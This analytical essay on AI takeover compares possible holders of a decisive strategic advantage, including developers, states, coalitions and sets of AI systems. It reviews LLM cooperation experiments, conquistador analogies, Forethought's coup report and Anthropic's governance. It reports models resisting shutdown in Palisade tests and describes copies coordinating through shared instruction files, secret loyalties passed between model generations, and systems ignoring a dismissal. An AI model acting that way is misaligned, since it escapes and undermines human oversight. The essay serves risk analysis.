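Arbel and colleagues also hope that A-corps that profit from trade and legal order would act together against one that turned on humanity. Carlsmith warns about this arrangement, in which people rely on agents B, C and D to restrain agent A. A group of A-corps strong enough to defend the legal order might also be strong enough to overthrow it, and their trade channels could help them coordinate.

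### Whether models cooperate with copies of themselves

Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI systems will care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would prevent their own shutdown. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But being told that they would never run again might have had the same effect on models that cared only about themselves.

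More of the evidence comes from games played by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

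The calculation changes if the players tend to think alike. Suppose that the other player makes the same choice as I do with probability s, and otherwise defects:

- If I cooperate, I get 2s + 0(1 − s) = 2s points on average.
- If I defect, the other player defects too, and I get 1 point.

Cooperating is better if s is greater than one half. Some philosophers reject this reasoning, because my choice does not cause the other player's. Others think that if my choice is good evidence of what the other player will do, I should take it into account.

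Kundu and colleagues told nine models to maximise their own points and gave them a figure, from 0 to 100 percent, for how similar the other player's decision-making was to theirs. Without this figure, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the figure rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, completing the change somewhere between 60 and 80 percent similarity. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of its decisions, but stopped cooperating at higher figures.

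Most of the models seem to have acted on calculation rather than loyalty to their own kind. Their written reasoning mentioned their own score in every setting and rarely the welfare of both players. When Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated, cooperation became worthwhile above 20 percent similarity, and three of the models were already cooperating almost all the time by about 10 to 30 percent.

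However, the models were bad at judging whether the similarity was real. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that the figure came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how another player thinks. Of the five models tested this way, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that such a figure was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 percent.

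In another test, pairs of models received similarity scores based on their answers to a very difficult exam. When the researchers calculated the scores from how often the answers agreed, the models almost always defected and earned an average of 1.02 points. When the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores, cooperated more and earned an average of 1.62. AI systems from different laboratories might therefore form a coalition because they overestimate how alike they are. The same mistake could later break up the coalition, when one system behaves in a way the others didn't predict. Kundu and colleagues tested mostly cheaper models, only ten times on each decision, so their figures are a rough guide to what the most capable systems would do.

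More capable models may not be more cooperative in general. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared seven families of models in a game in which players contribute to a common fund, and found that models designed to reason at length cooperated less than traditional ones. But Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote, found that more capable models tended to look more favourably on treating one's own choice as evidence about another player's. Such models might cooperate readily with their copies but refuse to help other agents, which would be worrying if those agents were AI systems that people relied on to restrain them.

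### When the copies have to do different things

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that they were playing with copies of themselves. The copies played once and could not communicate. The study scored the results of about 53,000 games against a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A score of 0 meant that the copies did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 meant the best possible joint result, and −1 meant the worst.

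Gemini 3.5 Flash got a perfect score in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna did almost as well in four, but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. The eleven smaller models did reasonably well when both copies had to choose the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when the copies had to choose different actions.

Copies struggle with such games because the same reasoning leads both to the same choice. Suppose two guards have to cover two doors. If each copy chooses the left door with probability p, they cover both doors with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. They could do better if each knew whether it was number one or number two, but Sinishaw and colleagues gave them no such labels.

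A takeover would require a lot of this kind of division of labour, since some copies would have to seize the power stations while others dealt with the army. These results suggest that copies would find it difficult to divide the work without communicating. But a numbered list of instances or a shared file of instructions might be enough, so anyone trying to prevent coordination would have to look for these as well as for secret conversations.

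Larger groups did worse. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested teams with four to six players in all, and once each player had three possible actions, almost every model scored below zero in almost every type of game. They left out the two strongest models because of the cost, so those models might not fail in the same way. Every model was told that it faced copies of itself, so the experiments don't show how much that information helped.

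Telling a model that it is playing against itself can even reduce cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two models played a game for 20 rounds. Each round, both received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. Long and Teplica multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. They told some models that the other player was "another AI agent" and falsely told others that they were playing against themselves.

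With both players instructed to prioritise collective welfare, all four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round when told they were playing against themselves. After Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasons, the reductions shrank to less than half a point for three models, and the fourth contributed slightly more. For players told to be selfish, the paper's text reports lower contributions but its table shows higher ones. These results suggest that a small change in wording can matter as much as the supposed identity of the other player.

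All three experiments rewarded each player separately. Under Carlsmith's rule, a copy that tries to maximise its own score is a separate agent, so the experiments tested how well different agents coordinate. They did not test what copies would do if they all wanted the same outcome for the world, the case where a unilateral advantage could be hidden among millions of instances.

### Whether models act alike without agreeing to

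AI systems could gain an advantage by making similar choices, even without cooperating. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), groups of three AI agents played ten rounds of a game. By the last rounds they had mostly stopped cooperating, but their choices had become more alike. Someone who watched only for cooperation might have concluded that the group had become less dangerous.

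Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured similarity directly in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some players were rewarded for giving the same answer as another player, some for giving a different answer, and some got no reward. People were compared with other people, and each model with a copy of itself. Even without a reward, each model was substantially more likely to match its copy than people were to match each other. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer when there was a reward.

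| | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the same answer | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for different answers | 4% | 27% |

Models were much better than people at matching one another's answers but much worse at giving different ones. Their written reasoning often described the right approach to differing, such as choosing something obscure, but two copies could easily choose the same obscure thing. They did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to write a long list of answers and choose one at random. Making the models' output more random also helped them differ, but it made them worse at matching, and even at extreme settings they remained worse than people at differing.

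Telling a model that it faced an identical copy, or another person, made little difference to these results, although it changed what the model wrote about the other player. AI systems may thus act alike without knowing that the others exist, and cutting off communication can't prevent this kind of similarity. Although naming the same city is very different from seizing power on the same day, the 10 percent figure in the example of the five developers depends only on copies making the same choice in the same circumstances, which is the tendency these experiments measured.

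Buying AI from several laboratories would probably reduce the danger but not remove it. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies, but were still better than people at matching each other's choices and worse at making different ones. Five developers with five different models would therefore be safer than five with the same model, but the 0.9 percent figure would still be too low because it treats their choices as independent.

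## Who controls the holder of the advantage

If a company or state had a decisive strategic advantage, somebody would have to decide what to do with it. As Bostrom pointed out, a very small group can direct a huge project. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them did not know they were working on a bomb, and the president and a few advisers decided to use it.

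Grace also pointed out that directing a project differs from directing the AI systems it produces. A chief executive might decide which models to train, but customers might then adapt those models to their own goals. The models might also pursue goals that nobody chose, in which case neither the chief executive nor the customers would control them.

A government that seized an AI laboratory could replace its directors within a day, but it would control the AI systems only if they obeyed whoever held the directors' jobs. If the systems obeyed one particular person, or nobody, the government would have the buildings and computers but not the advantage.

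Whether the holder uses the advantage also depends on who is in control. Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI that held the advantage to set up a singleton more readily than a group of people would. One reason is its attitude to risk. A commenter on Grace's post noted that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept a gamble between supremacy and ruin that a government would decline.

### Steering a state instead of fighting it

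In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo suggested that he and Christiano had been talking past each other about whether a company could gain the advantage, because small entities often gain control of large ones. He pictured a company taking over the US government through technology-assisted lobbying and activism, "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than going to war with it. He usually also assumed that AI systems had already taken over the company.

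If a company could steer the American government, its own size would matter much less. Anthropic would have to double almost ten times to reach half of world output, but the United States would have to double only once. The company could therefore skip most of the growth that makes a takeover by a single developer so hard to imagine.

In company law, for example, a person can control a company with only a small stake in it. Suppose someone owns 51 percent of one company, which owns 51 percent of a second, which owns 51 percent of a third. That person can decide what the third company does, but has a claim to only 0.51³, or about 13 percent, of its value.

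Companies have also captured states, but a small organization that captures a large one may draw the attention of a still larger one. In 1757 Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after persuading the commander of the ruler's army, Mir Jafar, to change sides. The company put Mir Jafar on the throne and within a decade was collecting Bengal's taxes. The British state then increased its control over the company, and in 1858 it took over the company's Indian territories.

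Influence over a government is usually narrow. A company that can get a tax reduced can't necessarily command the army. To gain a decisive strategic advantage through a government, the company would have to get its way even when generals, judges and voters strongly objected.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that small forces with only somewhat better technology and strategy have conquered enormous states. Much of his evidence comes from the sixteenth century.

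Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He went to Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital of more than 200,000 people, took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses. They returned the next year with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won.

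Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he entered Inca territory in 1532. He promised the emperor peace, then ambushed his retinue, captured him and gave orders to the empire through him for months. Afterwards the Spaniards ruled through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. Spain did not gain complete control until 1572.

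Both men gained a great deal by seizing an existing chain of command. A centralised empire meets the tests for a strategic unit more easily than a loose alliance does, but an intruder can take control of it by capturing one person. Control through a hostage was fragile, as Cortés lost the capital while he held the emperor and had to retake it by force.

Kokotajlo gives much of the credit for these conquests to diplomacy and strategy, which the Spaniards had practised in earlier conquests, rather than to weapons alone. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, he described military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like a better bet than rival rulers, and each victory brings allies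 for the next battle. A force of 500 that doubled with every victory would pass 100,000 after eight.

Critics reply that the allies did most of the conquering, and for their own reasons. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, between one soldier in 80 and one in 200 was Spanish. The peoples of Mexico were often hostile to one another, and many wanted help against whichever neighbour was strongest. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system would have human allies too, and that it might advise one side in a war between people and somehow be in charge when the war ended.

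The objection weakens the claim that a few hundred men were stronger than an empire, but it supports the claim that a small group can gain control of a large one. The Spaniards were about 1 percent of the winning side and ended up ruling the rest. Their allies had the numbers to throw them out but no way to decide together to do it.

The extent of Spanish control is also disputed. The Spaniards did not speak the local languages at first, so they worked through local elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk concluded that such control must have been crude. Another replied that Spain had nevertheless extracted enough wealth within a generation to cause inflation across Europe. A small group may therefore be able to take what it wants from a society without being able to direct it in detail.

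The other main objection is that disease helped the conquistadors win. Smallpox spread through Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war and a devastating epidemic. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests.

Kokotajlo replied in part that if a force can conquer a region 10,000 times its size after disease has killed 90 percent of the people, it can at least defeat opponents who outnumber it 1,000 to one. A critic answered that a society that has lost nine tenths of its people may also have lost its chain of command, and therefore far more than nine tenths of its strength. Kokotajlo also pointed to Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about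 a thousand European soldiers and no help from epidemics. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But Afonso wanted ports rather than empires and had more support from home than Cortés did, so his success doesn't show what Cortés could have done without smallpox.

The conquests are good evidence that starting size is a poor guide to who ends up in control, but weaker evidence about how often such attempts succeed. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved, though he noted there were no other empires of that size for them to find.

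### Coups that need few supporters

Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies, and even a dictator needs soldiers and officials. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if AI systems replaced those people. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Bostrom had already listed using AI to solve loyalty problems as one way a leading project could widen its advantage.

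The report is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons research, and that can replace soldiers and officials. Its three risk factors are open loyalty to one leader, secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

An institution might openly deploy AI systems that put its leader's orders first. A president who is commander-in-chief has a plausible reason to demand this of military AI. The systems may carry out illegal orders if nobody has settled what they should do when the president's orders conflict with the law. A war or other emergency would make a rushed decision more likely.

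A system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of this danger, especially once AI systems do most of the research. Each generation of systems might then pass the hidden loyalty to the next. A government that inspected a military system before buying it could be doing so years after the loyalty was introduced, and might have nobody with good enough AI to detect it.

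Exclusive access could begin as a safety measure. Developers may keep a dangerous model from the public and from most of their staff, but a chief executive or senior official might demand an exemption. If AI also replaces the researchers, the few people with full access may be the only ones who know what the model can do. They could use it to plan, persuade and find weaknesses in the law. A head of state with such help might gradually dismantle checks on power without using troops.

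A coup in the country that leads in AI could affect the rest of the world. If that country had a decisive strategic advantage, the plotters would gain it along with control of the government.

### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought recommends rules, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of power. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Independent auditors would check for such loyalties, and security measures would apply to even the most senior executives. Several officials would have to approve major orders to military AI. Legislators from all the main parties would learn what the best systems can do, and governments would avoid a single central AI project unless they needed one to reduce other risks.

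Some of these rules are hard to write. Inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so an instruction to obey the law would not prevent it. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what the law requires. If a system has to refuse some of a general's orders, somebody must decide in advance which ones, and that gives more power to whoever trains the system.

Forethought also wants armed forces to buy AI from several independent providers. Whether this helps depends on how much of the military a plotter needs. Suppose four providers each supply a quarter of the systems, and each provider has an independent 5 percent chance of supplying systems with a secret loyalty. The table shows the chance that enough systems are compromised.

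| Share of military AI needed for a coup | One provider | Four providers |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 5% | 0.05% |
| A quarter | 5% | 18.5% |

With four providers, a coup that needs more than half of the systems requires three providers to be compromised. Their systems must also be loyal to the same person, so the true risk is even lower than 0.05 percent. But if a coup needs only a quarter of the systems, compromising any one provider is enough, so having four raises the risk. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could prevent others from intervening. Several providers are therefore safer than one only if the uncompromised systems would fight back. The benefit also disappears if all four providers rely on the same developer's AI to design their products.

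A leader who wanted power could try to remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so even removable safeguards could prevent many attempts. It also argues that a government can't change a developer's terms of service by itself. A dispute in 2026 showed that a government can still stop doing business with a developer and punish it for those terms. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. According to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, the Pentagon ended an agreement with the company and in March declared it a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic challenged in court.

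A critic of the report argued that a human coup would also make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could hardly have people oversee those systems at the same time. Forethought makes the related point that systems that only pretend to be loyal might carry out a coup and later take power from the person who ordered it. This would be an example of the gap Grace described between directing a project and directing its AI.

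### The layers of control over Anthropic

It is harder to tell who controls a real developer than an imaginary one. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that they closed at $88.91 on 20 November, a price that values the whole company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Yet the people who bought those shares have almost no say in how the company is run.

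*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one special share, which it uses to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. If the trustees decide by majority, three people can choose most of the directors.

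Anthropic's seven co-founders hold another special share through a holding company. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders keep those votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares, but lose them if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so the public shareholders would decide the result.

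The trust's right to elect most of the board did not guarantee it a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), describes the board on 7 October, before the sale of shares. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three, the tie would have been broken by one of those other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check what it would take to dissolve the trust.

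Suppliers can put pressure on a developer by withholding computers, even if they have no vote. Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic that normally carry no votes. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, also supplies it with computing equipment and offers to help finance the payments.

Arrangements like the trust have a short and discouraging history. A Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, reported in Fortune (2026), examines companies that gave guardians of their mission the power to override investors. Only three had done so within a for-profit structure. One attempt failed spectacularly, another had already broken down once, and the third was Anthropic's.

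### What the government did in June

The US government restricted access to Anthropic's models without having a seat on the company's board. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that in practice Anthropic had to shut the models down worldwide, because it can't check the nationality of its users on that scale. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the order also applied to foreign employees who had helped to create the models.

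About two weeks later, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). They had been unavailable to the public for 19 days.

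Lawfare observed in June that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog cast doubt on whether export law covered the case. That made little difference in the short run, because Anthropic complied long before any court could have settled the question.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI faced this pressure. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted.

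These events suggest that a leading developer could not easily steer the American government in 2026, since Anthropic could not stop one department from withdrawing its best products. They are weaker evidence about a future company whose AI gives far better political advice than anyone else has, or one whose aims the president shares. Few people were involved on the government's side of the dispute, so a small group that gained influence over the Commerce Department could have used the same power against a rival developer.

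### Who would decide in a crisis

In a crisis, formal authority is useful only to people who can act in time and make others obey. If a model began to behave dangerously one afternoon, the engineers on duty and the chief executive would decide whether to switch it off. The board might meet that evening. The trust could replace directors, but the new directors would have to learn what had happened and agree on what to do. A shareholder vote would probably take weeks.

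OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how formal authority can fail. The board was entitled to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so. The employees had no vote, but nearly all of them threatened to leave, and the company could not function without them. Altman was back in charge within five days.

Employees would lose that power if AI systems could do their work. A board that dismissed a chief executive might then find that the data centres still accepted the chief executive's password, or that the AI systems treated the dismissal as invalid. Control of the company could depend more on who has access to the models than on who owns shares. Forethought's recommendation that no executive should be able to bypass security would therefore also help ensure that a board's decisions take effect.

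The US government would probably win a dispute with a US developer if it lasted more than a few days. It can send police to the data centres, and Anthropic's compliance in June suggests that it wouldn't have to. But it could stop a developer more easily than it could direct one. To use a model for something its developers opposed, officials would need staff willing to help, or AI systems that would obey their new owners.

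The government would also have to know that there was a crisis. It could see that Anthropic was selling Mythos 5 because customers were using it. A developer that kept its best model for internal research would have no customers using that model, so export controls would affect the developer mainly by excluding foreign staff. Bostrom expected large projects to be easy to monitor but thought that a small project kept secret from the start might be very hard to find. A small, secret group inside a large developer would have the developer's resources and be as hard to find as a small project.

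Who controls the holder of the advantage depends on how fast events move. The chief executive and a few engineers would make the decisions in a crisis that lasted hours. The board and staff might make them in one that lasted days, and the government could in a longer one if it was following events. An intelligence explosion would shift power towards the people who work most directly with the AI systems, and perhaps towards the systems themselves.

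### Five holders compared

The table assumes that each holder is already powerful enough to gain the advantage, and shows what it would take to control that holder.

| Holder | Who must agree | What they must hold | How they could lose control | Who outside could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The chief executive, plus enough directors and staff to carry out the plan; fewer people if AI replaces staff | Model weights, computing power and knowledge of what the best models can do; force, or influence over a state that has it | The board dismisses the chief executive, staff leave, someone steals the weights, or the models stop obeying | Its home government; suppliers of chips and data centres |
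| Coalition | Every member that could wreck the plan by leaving, or the joint command if there is one | Chip supply, shared models, combined armed forces and a way to detect cheating | Members leave or sell secrets, or one member takes over the joint project | Rival states, especially nuclear powers; suppliers outside the coalition |
| State | The head of government and the officers and officials who carry out orders, or whoever controls the AI that replaces them | Armed forces, data centres, access to the best models and intelligence about rivals | Plotters stage a coup, a developer captures the government, or military AI obeys someone else | Nuclear-armed rivals; foreign suppliers of essential equipment |
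| World economy | Today, nobody can agree on its behalf; a body that steered it would need the consent or defeat of every strong state | Essential supplies such as chips, the power to tax, reliable economic data and enough force to overcome resistance | Firms move or evade the rules, people stop being necessary, or one bloc comes to dominate | Almost nobody, because nearly everyone is part of it |
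| Set of AI systems | Nobody else if they are one agent; enough separate agents to win if they are a coalition; no agreement at all if they merely act alike | Their own weights, computers and electricity, and people or machines to act for them; a way to communicate if they need to coordinate | Successors have different goals, members betray one another, or people regain the computers | People who still control weapons, electricity and data centres; AI systems with other goals |
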